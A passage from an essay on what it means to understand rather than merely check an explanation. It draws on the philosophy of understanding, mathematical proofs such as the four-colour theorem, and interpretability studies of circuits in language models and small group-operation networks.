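3. Anyone who understands the explanation can do this for at least some such cases.
4. Therefore the memoriser does not understand the explanation.
5. Therefore a person can know every claim in an explanation without understanding it.

Some philosophers accept most of this but deny that it shows anything special about understanding. Sliwa argues in *Understanding and Knowing* that understanding consists entirely of knowledge, with no need to posit a new state of mind. Khalifa holds that to understand why something happened is to know a correct explanation of it. He accepts that understanding involves abilities, but thinks they are the ordinary ones scientists use to test hypotheses and discard the bad ones. Emily Sullivan adds that even simple knowledge takes ability. For example, a person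 knows that a traffic light is red only if they would have noticed had it been green.

On this view, the memoriser lacks understanding only because they know too few facts. They know the results of the experiments but not general facts about dependence, such as that "Dallas" determines which state the model uses but has little effect on whether it names a capital. If they learned enough facts of this kind, the objection goes, they would understand the circuit as well as anyone.

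The usual reply is that a person can memorise the longer list too. Grimm mentions a Lewis Carroll dialogue in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but will not draw the conclusion. Achilles persuades the tortoise to accept a further premise, that the conclusion follows from the others, but the tortoise still does not draw it. Accepting a statement about what follows is different from seeing that it follows. In the same way, the memoriser could learn the general fact about "Dallas" as one more sentence to recite, and again be unable to answer the next question. Palmira's *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* goes further and argues that knowledge is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding.

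Defenders of the knowledge view can reject the first premise and argue that someone who can only recite a "because" claim may not really know it. Grimm takes this possibility seriously, since the boy at the fire might be repeating the chief's words like a parrot, or might believe only that whatever the chief said is true. Grimm suspects that it is hard, and may be impossible, to accept that one thing happened because of another without grasping that a change in one would have led to a change in the other. If so, anyone who knows the cause already has some understanding.

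This response seems to work, but it requires more of knowledge. A reviewer can run an experiment and confirm that suppressing "Dallas" lowers the Texas features without seeing what else must follow, and so without gaining the richer kind of knowledge the response describes. Checking therefore differs from understanding whichever side is right, and the remaining dispute is largely about whether to call the predictor's advantage "knowledge". Strevens allows that grasping might be a special kind of knowledge, and Grimm himself describes understanding as knowledge of causes.

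The two sides also differ over how little is enough for understanding. Bradford Skow argues that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid and still not understand why it turned red, if they have no idea how acid does this. Grimm thinks that such a strict standard would rule out most everyday understanding, and Sliwa would say that the person understands a little. Khalifa, Sliwa, Hills and Grimm could all agree that the predictor understands the Dallas circuit better than the memoriser.

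Whether one person can pass understanding on to another matters to anyone who relies on a reviewer's report. A traveller can learn when the next train leaves just by being told, but the classicist Myles Burnyeat argued that understanding does not spread so easily. Hills's reason is that understanding involves skill, and nobody acquires a skill just by hearing about it. Grimm answers that a colleague who explains her lateness with the word "traffic" does pass on her understanding, because her listener already knows how traffic makes people late. Similarly, when an auditor gives a regulator a list of confirmed claims about a circuit, how much understanding the regulator gains depends on what the regulator already knows about networks.

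### Understanding the explanation and understanding the network

So far, "understanding the circuit" has meant either understanding the explanation or using it to understand the network. If the explanation is false, a reviewer can do the first but not the second.

Strevens illustrates the gap between understanding an explanation and understanding what it is meant to explain with young-earth creationists, who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. He supposes that some of them have worked out a detailed account and grasp every part of it. They still do not understand how the canyon formed, because it did not form that way. People can understand false theories very well, as historians of chemistry understand phlogiston theory, an abandoned account of burning. Strevens calls this "understanding with" a theory, and measures it by the range of phenomena a person can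 use the theory to explain, whether or not the explanations are correct.

The philosopher John Greco makes a related distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle. A good map of midtown Manhattan is a vehicle for understanding the streets, which are the object. A visitor can study the map for its own sake and learn its colours and symbols thoroughly without finding out whether the streets are where the map shows them.

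An attribution graph is a map of this kind, and the mistake is easy to make with it because the graph describes the replacement model, not the original network. If the Dallas diagram had been right about the replacement model but wrong about Claude 3.5 Haiku, the predictor would have understood the explanation completely, and the replacement model too, but would have been wrong about Haiku. The predictor's fluent answers would not have revealed the error.

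A wrong prediction can therefore come from the explanation or from the person using it. The diagram implies that suppressing the Texas features will make "Austin" less likely, so if a predictor expects this and the experiment on Haiku contradicts it, the diagram may be wrong. If the enthusiast says that the model will still answer "Austin" without "say a capital", the mistake is the enthusiast's, because the diagram does not support that answer. Comparing someone's answers with what the explanation implies tests whether they understand it, while comparing those implications with what the network does tests whether the explanation is true of the network. Understanding the network requires success in both comparisons, so it always depends on some checking, by the reviewer or by someone else.

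### Explanations that are strictly false

Some false explanations seem to help people understand. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases with a model in which distant molecules exert no force on one another, although real molecules do. Catherine Elgin argues that scientists gain genuine understanding from such simplifications, and concludes that understanding does not require strict truth as knowledge does. She compares a simplified model to a paint sample. The colour on the card may differ slightly from the colour in the tin, but the card still shows the customer the shade. On her account, a good simplified model displays some feature that the real system has.

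Strevens agrees that such models give understanding but denies that they are false in the relevant sense. He thinks scientists read them by convention, so that setting the forces between distant molecules to zero means that those forces make no difference to the behaviour in question. If that is true, the explanation is correct. The creationists have no such defence, because their account is wrong about what formed the canyon.

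Every published circuit diagram is a simplification in this sense. Read literally, the Dallas diagram would be false, since Haiku does not produce "Austin" with six groups of features and nothing else. On Strevens's reading, leaving parts out amounts to claiming that they make no difference, which is the coverage claim. A reviewer can then test the simplification with researchers' methods for testing coverage. Elgin's account is more permissive, because it allows that the diagram might improve someone's understanding by showing a two-step pattern that the network really has, even if some of the missing parts do make a difference.

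The diagram leaves out the late feature that makes "Austin" less likely. Whether this matters depends on what the diagram is supposed to explain. The omission may do no harm if the question is why the model ranked "Austin" first, but it matters if the question is why "Austin" had a probability of 98 per cent and not 99. Strevens's account seems the better guide for a reviewer here, because it gives a reason to ask exactly which behaviour the researchers want to explain, and it separates harmless omissions from serious ones. Elgin's account better describes how people learn from rough pictures, but it gives less help in deciding when a picture is too rough.

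### Explanatory faithfulness and explanatory virtues

Interpretability researchers have begun to draw on this philosophy. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) follow Strevens and Khalifa in holding that a person understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then try to say what makes an explanation of a network accurate.

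Ordinary faithfulness compares outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and contrast it with *explanatory faithfulness*. An explanation *E* is explanatorily faithful to a model *M*, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that at each layer *i*

**s***ᵢ* ≈ **x***ᵢ*

where **s***ᵢ* is the internal state that *E* implies for layer *i*, and **x***ᵢ* is the state that *M* actually has there. Consider two explanations of the Dallas result, one in which the model finds the state and then its capital, and another in which it has memorised that "Austin" follows this sentence. Both predict the same output on this prompt, so they tie on behavioural faithfulness. Only one of them implies that the middle layers should contain something that stands for Texas.

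An explanation in words gives a label such as "Texas" rather than activations, so applying the definition requires someone to translate between the two and decide how close a match is close enough. The verdict can depend on that decision, as with the modular-addition network that Palumbo and colleagues tested.

The definition also relies on the idea that every network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the "ur-explanation" and argue is unique. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that a network has one true set of parts. One biologist may study organs and another the cells inside them, and neither has the only correct description. Similarly, researchers who look for features in a network find more or fewer of them depending on the settings they choose. Williams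 and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. If they are right, two quite different circuit explanations of one behaviour might both be accurate, and a reviewer could understand the network through either.

Since nobody can look up the ideal explanation, researchers need other signs that they are close to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, were partly responding to a case in which two groups had studied networks on the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that both looked valid but contradicted each other. They collect a set of *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, from several traditions in the philosophy of science. In the definitions, P(*x* | *E*) is the probability that the explanation *E* gives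 to the results *x*. Some of the main virtues are:

- **Accuracy:** P(*x* | *E*) is high for the results that researchers already had when they devised *E*.
- **Fruitfulness:** P(*x* | *E*) is high for results that they did not yet have.
- **Co-explanation:** *E* accounts for the results together better than it accounts for each of them separately. The measure is log [P(*x* | *E*) / ∏ P(*xᵢ* | *E*)], where *xᵢ* is a single result and ∏ means the product over all of them.
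- **Simplicity:** *E* posits few entities, has a short description, or is the output of a short computer program.
- **Being hard to vary:** no small change to *E* would raise its score on log P(*x* | *E*) − *k*(*E*), where *k* measures how complicated *E* is.

Some invented numbers show how co-explanation works. Suppose an explanation implies that the California and Georgia swaps will either both succeed or both fail, with even odds. Each swap has a 0.5 probability of success, and the probability that both succeed is also 0.5. The ratio is 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 2, so the score, its base-2 logarithm, is 1. If another explanation implies that the swaps are independent, each with even odds, the probability that both succeed is 0.25, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. The two explanations fit each result equally well, and the first scores higher because it connects the results.

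The last virtue discourages adding clauses just to excuse an explanation's failures. Suppose researchers add a clause to the Dallas explanation about why places outside the United States need a stronger push. If the clause raises the logarithm of the accuracy by 4 and the complexity by 6, the score falls by 2 and the explanation is better without it. If the clause instead raises the logarithm of the accuracy by 8, with the same increase in complexity, the score rises by 2 and the original explanation was not hard to vary.

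Ayonrinde and Jaburi used their framework to compare several ways of producing explanations, including circuit analysis. They found that current methods often neglect simplicity, general laws, and the virtues an explanation gains by connecting separate results. They thought compact proofs were promising because they took account of many of the virtues.

On Wilkenfeld's account, several of these virtues also make an explanation easier to understand, since a simple explanation that connects many results is a compressed one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value them as signs of truth instead, but if a network works through many unrelated special cases, a simple explanation of it will be easy to understand and wrong. Their case for interpretability depends on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well,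 and they say the project would be intractable without it. Most of the Haiku researchers' graphs gave no satisfying insight, so it would be unwise to treat simplicity as strong evidence of truth for any particular circuit.

### A working definition

For judging circuits, a reviewer understands an explanation to the extent that they grasp how its parts depend on one another. They show this by using the explanation to answer new questions, meaning questions whose answers were not among the claims they received. They understand the network through the explanation only if the explanation is also correct about the network, at least in the respects that matter to the question.

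This definition borrows from most of the accounts. The grasp of dependence comes from Grimm and Strevens, and the emphasis on use from Hills and de Regt. Khalifa and Sliwa could accept it too, if they may count the grasp as knowledge. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, similarly say that grasping something about a system involves using it to draw inferences, make decisions or complete further tasks. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. It could mistake an apple for a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. Researchers then found neurons in the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knew how these neurons fitted into the rest of the model could explain the mistake and predict what CLIP would do with other labels.

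Correct answers are evidence of understanding but not the same thing, because a person might guess correctly, or might understand without being able to explain, as with the orrery. A varied set of questions is therefore more informative than a single question. Asking people how well they think they understand is a poor substitute, because the enthusiast would rate their own understanding highly.

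Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. One reviewer could predict the effect of changing a single part of the Dallas circuit, another could predict the effect of changing two at once, and a third could also say on which other prompts the same circuit should appear. Reviewers can also differ in how precise their predictions are and how much prompting they need. So if someone says a reviewer "understands" a circuit, it is reasonable to ask which questions the reviewer can answer.

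## Mathematical proofs that are checked but not understood

Circuit explanations are only a few years old, but people have asked for centuries whether checking every step of an argument is enough to understand it. Mathematical proofs are a good case for studying this question because a reader can check each step separately, and each step is either valid or not.

### Descartes, Poincaré and Bourbaki

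In his seventeenth-century *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, René Descartes considered someone who learns how a magnitude A relates to B, then how B relates to C, C to D, and D to E. This person does not yet see how A relates to E, and cannot work it out without remembering all four relations. Descartes's remedy was to run through the series repeatedly, until he could go from beginning to end so quickly that he hardly relied on memory and seemed to see the whole at once. He did this partly for certainty, since missing one step makes the conclusion uncertain. He also thought the exercise taught people how propositions depend on one another and made them better at discovering new ones. He wrote that people who remember all the proofs of others will still not be mathematicians if they cannot solve problems themselves.

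Descartes thought that a person comes to see the whole by going over the parts often enough, but the French mathematician Henri Poincaré thought this could fail. In *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, Poincaré (1905) describes a reader who has checked every elementary step of a proof and can recite the steps in order, but has still missed what makes the proof a unity. He compares this reader to a naturalist who has only ever looked at an elephant through a microscope and so doesn't know the animal, and to someone who watches a game of chess knowing only how the pieces move. The spectator can confirm that every move is legal, but understanding the game means knowing why the player chose one legal move over another.

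*Understanding in mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2024) quotes a later passage in which Poincaré says that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order and not another. It also quotes Bourbaki, the collective pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians, who wrote in 1950 that nobody has really understood a proof if they have only verified its deductions without trying to see the ideas behind them.

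Poincaré still thought that people needed to check proofs. His example was the belief that every continuous function has a derivative, or equivalently that every unbroken curve has a tangent. This is false, but earlier mathematicians would have found it obvious. He suggested that they went wrong because people cannot picture a line without width. He concluded that only logic gives certainty, and that people need intuition to invent a proof or to follow the inventor's reasons.

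### Grasping the plan of a proof

Hamami and Morris try to say exactly what the person who has only checked a proof lacks. On their account, understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. Their example is a proof that *n*² + 3*n* is even for every integer *n*. If *n* is even, it equals 2*k* for some integer *k*, and

*n*² + 3*n* = (2*k*)² + 3(2*k*) = 2(2*k*² + 3*k*)

which is even. If *n* is odd, it equals 2*k* + 1, and

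*n*² + 3*n* = (2*k* + 1)² + 3(2*k* + 1) = 2(2*k*² + 5*k* + 2)

which is also even. Every integer is even or odd, so the claim holds for all of them.

A person verifying this proof goes through the algebra line by line and confirms that the last line is the claim. The plan has a different shape. It is a tree that starts from the intention to prove the theorem and divides it into smaller intentions:

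1. Show that *n*² + 3*n* is even when *n* is even.
2. Show that *n*² + 3*n* is even when *n* is odd.
3. Infer that it is even for every integer.

The two intentions "to show" divide again, until every branch ends in a single inference that the reader can carry out. To understand the proof fully, the reader must reconstruct this tree and be able to reproduce the reasoning that led from each intention to the smaller ones below it. Here that reasoning is easy for anyone who knows that a standard way to prove something about all integers is to treat the even and odd ones separately.

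The steps of the written proof also appear in a different order from the one in which the author chose them. The inference that combines the two cases comes last in the proof, but it belongs to the author's first decision. Hamami and Morris compare this to planning a trip by air, where the bus to the airport may be one of the last things a traveller chooses but one of the first they use.

This account plausibly explains why readers who understand a proof can apply it to new cases. A reader who has the plan could try it on *n*² + 5*n*, where it works, and on *n*² + 2*n*, where the odd case gives 4*k*² + 8*k* + 3, which is odd, so the claim is false. The account also allows for degrees of understanding. Since the plan is a tree, an examiner can identify which branches a reader has reconstructed, and Hamami and Morris propose measuring understanding by the proportion reconstructed.

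A reader could still understand a proof well and wonder why the theorem is true. The logician Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, illustrates this with two proofs of one theorem, that if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². School algebra proves it:

(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

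Anyone can check this equation by multiplying out both sides, since the terms −2*abcd* and +2*abcd* on the right cancel. Avigad says the calculation leaves the result mysterious. It is hard to see how anyone would have thought of the equation.

The other proof uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. The norm of such a number, written *N*, is the number multiplied by its mirror image *a* − *bi*, which gives *a*² + *b*². So a sum of two squares is a norm. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, because a calculation stays valid when *i* and −*i* are switched throughout. If *x* = *N*(α) and *y* = *N*(β), then *xy* = *N*(αβ), which is also a sum of two squares. In the example, (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*, which gives 4² + 7². Using the mirror image of the second number, (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*, which gives 8² + 1². The algebraic identity now looks like a consequence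 of something simpler, and the reader can see where both ways of writing 65 come from.

Mathematicians often publish new proofs of old theorems, even when the existing proof is just as certain. Avigad takes this as evidence that they want understanding as well as certainty. He describes understanding as a set of abilities, including the ability to discover the proof and others like it.

### The four-colour theorem

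The best-known dispute about a proof that nobody could check by hand concerns the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough for any map if no two neighbouring countries may share one. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) traces the question to Francis Guthrie, who noticed in 1852 that he needed only four colours for the counties of England.

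Alfred Kempe published a supposed proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. He assumed that some maps need a fifth colour and took the smallest such map, which would need only four colours if any country were removed. He drew each country as a point and joined the points of neighbouring countries. Leonhard Euler had already shown that every such drawing has a point with at most five neighbours. Kempe's plan was to remove that point, colour the rest with four colours, then put the point back and give it one of the same four colours, which would contradict the assumption.

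If the point has three neighbours or fewer, one colour is always free. If it has four, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it, we can follow every path from the red neighbour that uses only red and green points. If no path reaches the green neighbour, swapping red and green along all of them turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing point. If a path does reach the green neighbour, that path and the missing point form a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so the same swap with blue and yellow will work.

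With five neighbours, the argument needs more than one swap, and the swaps can interfere with each other. Percy Heawood found this mistake 11 years after Kempe announced his proof, but hesitated to report it, partly because he found the approach elegant. Later mathematicians kept the smallest counterexample and the colour swaps, but replaced Kempe's six cases with far more. They needed a list of configurations such that every map contains at least one of them and none of them can occur in a smallest counterexample.

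In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed such a list, eventually with 1,482 configurations, and used computers to deal with each one. The computations took more than 1,200 hours, and they said that nobody could check them by hand. They acknowledged that the computations made the proof longer than people had traditionally accepted.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was a new kind of proof. *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (Lamberov, 2024) summarises his view that a traditional proof convinces people, can be surveyed (gone through and checked, as if constructing it again), and can be written in a formal language. Nobody could survey the machine part of the new proof, so mathematicians had to give up either the claim that the four-colour theorem had a proof or the requirement that proofs be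 surveyable.

Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon. If Simon says a famous conjecture is true, the Martians accept it without asking for a proof. Tymoczko thought that mathematicians who accept the computer's result are in much the same position.

One good reply to this is that people built the computer and can explain how it works, whereas nobody can explain how Simon does it. Another is that the machine's steps are ordinary mathematical steps, which a person with enough time could check. Some proofs by people are far too long for most readers too. Robertson and Seymour's proof of one theorem, for example, fills 20 articles and nearly 600 pages. Paul Teller argued in 1980 that surveyability is a feature of human mathematics and not of mathematics as such. Philosophers have also debated whether a computation like this is more like a proof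 or an experiment, and Secco and Pereira (2017) use Ludwig Wittgenstein's version of that distinction to argue that some of the supposed problems aren't real.

People also disagree about what troubled mathematicians at the time. In Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Ellen Gethner recalls arguments about whether anyone could trust the proof, since a surge of electricity might have made the computer miss the one configuration that mattered. William Thurston, whom Avigad quotes, thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He believed people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true.

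Later events support Thurston. In 1997 another team published a simpler proof that still needed a computer to check 633 configurations. Mathematicians accepted it immediately, but the dissatisfaction continued. In March 2026 six researchers, including the graph theorist Carsten Thomassen, posted a third computer proof, with 8,202 configurations. Thomassen helped design its strategy and has no doubt that four colours are enough, but he told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof without a computer.

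The latest proof is impossible to check by hand, but it still improved mathematicians' understanding of the subject. The team wanted configurations that they could deal with at the same time, so they looked in regions where every point has exactly six neighbours, which earlier proofs had avoided. This led to a much faster way of colouring a map. For a map with *n* countries, the 1997 method takes about *n*² steps and the new one about *n* log *n*. For a million countries, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly a trillion steps against 20 million. The researchers are now applying what they learned to maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut.

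### Local and global surveyability

In response to Tymoczko, *The surveyability of mathematical proof* (Bassler, 2006) distinguished local from global surveyability. In Lamberov's explanation, a person surveys a proof locally if they follow each transition between steps, and globally if they grasp its structure and general idea. By this standard, the Appel and Haken proof is globally surveyable, because its strategy fits into a paragraph and the relations between its main parts are clear. It is not locally surveyable, because its many steps and about 500 different rules are too much for anyone to follow. Poincaré's reader has the opposite problem, since they have followed every step but cannot see how the steps fit together.

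Lamberov adds an intermediate kind, which he calls "mesoscopic", where a person takes in elementary steps as a group. He mentions Georges Gonthier's version of the four-colour proof, written for Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. Gonthier's version turned parts of the computer search into explicit pieces of proof that people could inspect.

A reader can sometimes tell from the overall argument that a proof is wrong before finding the faulty step, because the same argument would also prove something false. For example, a proof of the four-colour theorem that never uses the fact that the map is flat must be wrong. It would also apply to five points that are all joined to one another, which need five colours and cannot occur in a flat map. Someone reading line by line could easily miss the error, because the faulty step may look much like the sound ones, but a reader who asks where the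 proof uses flatness will immediately notice that it doesn't.

If the conclusion of a proof is false, at least one step or starting assumption must be wrong, even if it takes decades to find. Lamberov mentions Dehn's lemma, a result in topology that mathematicians accepted in 1910 based on a proof with a gap that nobody filled until 1957. A checker that verified every step would have found the gap.

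### Proofs written by machines

Lean, like Coq, is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs. Users write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Writing these proofs by hand is tedious because they are so long, and a single mistake invalidates the whole proof. AI systems have made this much easier. In April 2026, Avigad reported that AI systems could match gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for exceptional school students. Some wrote formal proofs for a proof assistant to check, and others wrote ordinary proofs for human referees. Systems were also producing new results, with formal or ordinary proofs, with only modest help from users, and he thought it hard to predict what they would do even a few months later.

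Such a proof can be certain even if nobody has read it. Avigad mentions earlier programs, called solvers, that settle problems by working through huge numbers of logical combinations and can produce proofs that take up terabytes. He says that formal proofs do not convey the same understanding as ordinary ones. Thurston compared people who want only answers to a beginner who prints the first 10,000 primes and then finds that the list was not what they wanted.

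A machine-written proof can still have a plan for a reader to find. In one method that Avigad describes, a language model sketches a proof and conventional software fills in the details, so there may be a readable outline from the start. Hamami and Morris consider a proof by an AI system that has learned from human proofs, and say that readers can reasonably treat it as if a rational planner had produced it. They point out that people already do this with proofs that someone found by luck. Later mathematicians can also understand a proof better than its author did, as happened with some of Euler's and Gauss's work in number theory, which anticipated methods that had not yet been developed. A proof that Lean has accepted suits this sort of study because the reader knows that every step is valid and only has to work out what the steps are for.

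Avigad also argues that mathematicians trust an ordinary proof because they understand it, since it leaves out too much for anyone to be confident in it by imagining the full formal version. If so, understanding has always been one of the ways they check proofs. Once a program does the checking, they no longer need understanding for that purpose, though they still need it to extend the result or use its ideas elsewhere.

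A person also has to confirm that the formal theorem means what people think it means. Suppose someone writes the theorem about *n*² + 3*n* in a formal language but defines "even" as "equal to 2*k* for some fraction *k*". Every integer is then even, including 7, which is twice 7/2. The program would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not establish the intended theorem. Poincaré made the general point that when mathematicians replace a vague idea with a precise definition, they can prove things about the defined object, but only experience can show that a real object matches the definition.

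### How far the comparison with circuits goes

An interpretability reviewer can be in much the same position as Poincaré's chess spectator. The reviewer may be able to confirm that the California swap produced "Sacramento" without knowing why anyone would do that experiment.

The plan account applies only partly to circuits. A reader might reconstruct a plan such as "find the state, then find its capital" from the diagram, but training produced the circuit and nobody planned it. The lack of an original plan matters little for a lucky proof, because any sensible plan that leads to the same valid steps will do. But a sensible plan for a circuit might fit the diagram and still be wrong about the network.

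Poincaré's warning about definitions applies to Somani's rebuilt network and to replacement models, because only experiments can show whether the original network matches them.

The comparison with mathematical proofs fails because a circuit explanation's organisation claim can be false even if its label, link, grouping and coverage claims have each passed a test. Most of these tests tolerate some error, and their results hold for particular prompts and particular ways of altering the network. In a proof, if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, the last line is true, however many steps there are. Lean relies on this rule, as did everyone who accepted the four-colour theorem without reading the computer's part of the proof.

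A valid proof stays valid whatever mathematicians discover later, but finding one more component can overturn an explanation of a network. If the researchers had missed the arrow directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", their tests of the path through Texas would have come out the same, and they would have concluded that the model reasons only in two steps.

This makes it harder to divide the work as mathematicians did with the four-colour theorem, where people understood the strategy and a computer checked the cases. A reviewer could understand the two-step explanation and have a program run thousands of interventions. The results would be useful evidence, but they would not settle whether the explanation is right, because the interventions are a sample and don't cover every case, as the 1,482 configurations in the four-colour proof did.

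Interpretability also differs from mathematics in what is unknown at the start. Before 1976 nobody knew whether four colours were always enough, so mathematicians learned something they badly wanted to know even from a proof that nobody could survey. Researchers can learn that a model answers "Austin" just by running it. They study its circuits to get an explanation, which a proof checker does not certify even in mathematics. The closest counterpart to a theorem is a guarantee about how a network behaves over a range of inputs, which researchers can sometimes prove for small networks.

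Kempe's flawed proof of the four color theorem is a reason for reviewers to be careful with elegant explanations. People could follow its strategy and found it convincing, and no one noticed the error for 11 years. Heawood refuted the proof with a single case where it failed. A circuit explanation that fails on one prompt usually just gets a slightly lower score, so reviewers have to decide how many failures are too many.

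## Why checked parts can leave the whole in doubt

A reviewer who has checked every claim in a circuit explanation may think that they have checked the explanation. Their reasoning would be:

1. Every claim in the explanation has passed a test.
2. A claim that has passed a test is true.
3. The explanation consists entirely of its claims.
4. Therefore the explanation is true.

Premise 2 is generous, but the argument has a problem even if we grant it. The tests give only indirect evidence about the organisation claim, and for most networks researchers can check only a sample of the ways the coverage claim might fail. If "every claim" includes those two, the reviewer can rarely justify premise 1. If it leaves them out, premise 3 is false, because an explanation also describes how the parts combine and implies that nothing else matters.

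An explanation can be right about every part it describes and still be wrong because it omits something, as the Dallas explanation would have been if it had left out the shortcut.

Parts can also affect one another, so a reviewer who tests them separately may overlook a part that has a backup. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later components can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. They compare this with the zebra finch, a songbird whose singing is disrupted immediately when one song region of its brain is suddenly silenced, but only temporarily when that region is permanently damaged. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so its effect is a poor guide to what the silenced region does.

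Even if no part is missing and no part compensates for another, two accounts of the whole can fit the same facts about the parts. In the best-studied case, the networks were small enough for researchers to inspect every number in them.

### Two explanations of the same small networks

The networks learn to combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five books on a shelf, including leaving every book in place. Doing one rearrangement and then another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120, and each rearrangement can be reversed, so mathematicians call the collection a group. Given two rearrangements *x* and *y*, the network has to pick the one that has the same effect as *y* followed by *x*. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs.

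The network has one layer of 128 neurons. Neuron *i* has a stored number *l*ᵢ(*x*) for each possible *x* and another, *r*ᵢ(*y*), for each possible *y*. It adds the two and replaces a negative total with zero. The score of each possible answer *z* is then

score(*z*) = bias(*z*) + Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*z*) × max(0, *l*ᵢ(*x*) + *r*ᵢ(*y*))

where *u*ᵢ(*z*) is how strongly neuron *i* favours *z*, and bias(*z*) is a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the question. The network picks the answer with the highest score. After enough training, it gets practically every question right.

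Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks using what mathematicians call representations. A representation gives each rearrangement a matrix (a square grid of numbers) so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. The simplest useful one has a single number in each grid. People can produce any rearrangement by swapping two books at a time, and it gets +1 if this takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Two odd rearrangements in a row make an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1. Another, the standard representation, uses 4-by-4 matrices. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network does three things:

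1. It looks up the matrices for *x* and *y*.
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix of the correct answer.
3. For each possible answer *z*, it multiplies the result by the matrix for the reverse of *z* and adds up the diagonal. This total is highest when the two matrices cancel out, which happens when *z* is correct.

Chughtai and colleagues tested every step. Two representations, the standard one and the one based on odd and even permutations, accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. The stored numbers varied in only 17 of a possible 120 independent ways, exactly the number those two representations need. The researchers could also recover the matrix of the correct answer from the neurons' activity. When they removed the standard representation's version of that matrix, the network's loss (a measure of error) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55; random guessing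 gives about 4.8. When they instead replaced the neurons' activity with exact entries from the matrix, the loss fell by 70 per cent.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. Their explanation doesn't need matrices. The 120 rearrangements fall into five classes of 24 according to where they send the fifth book. Classes like these are examples of cosets, and Stander and colleagues found that a typical neuron stores nearly the same number for every member of a class. One of their example neurons tests whether the two rearrangements together move the fifth book to first place. It stores these numbers:

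| Place on the shelf | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for *y*, if *y* moves the fifth book to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for *x*, if *x* moves the book in this place to first place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If *y* moves the fifth book to place 2 and *x* moves the book in place 2 to first place, the numbers are −2 and 2, which cancel. They cancel only when the places match, which is exactly when the fifth book ends up first, so a positive total rules out every answer that puts the fifth book first. Negative totals become zero, so other neurons with the signs reversed must cover those cases. With neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing places, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

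Stander and colleagues tested their explanation thoroughly too. They trained 128 networks on rearrangements of five objects and 100 on rearrangements of six. More than 99.2 per cent of the neurons at least partly fitted the pattern for some kind of coset, and most of those fitted it almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. They argued that most of the evidence for the matrix explanation fitted theirs equally well. For example, a network that counts how many cosets two rearrangements share produces scores that resemble the diagonal totals. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the simple case of +1 and −1.

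### What both explanations missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, combined the two explanations using a geometric pattern that both groups had overlooked. The pattern is easiest to picture with four books and a tetrahedron whose corners are numbered 1 to 4. Every rearrangement of the books corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron that shuffles its corners in the same way, and a 3-by-3 matrix describes that movement. Five books need a four-dimensional shape with five corners, but the principle is the same.

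In the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe, all the neurons share one direction, which we can think of as "up", so every corner has a height. Each neuron is concerned with two corners, *c* and *d*, which may be the same. Its total is

(height of *d* after undoing *x*) − (height of *c* after doing *y*)

and if this is positive, the neuron counts against every answer that moves *c* to *d*.

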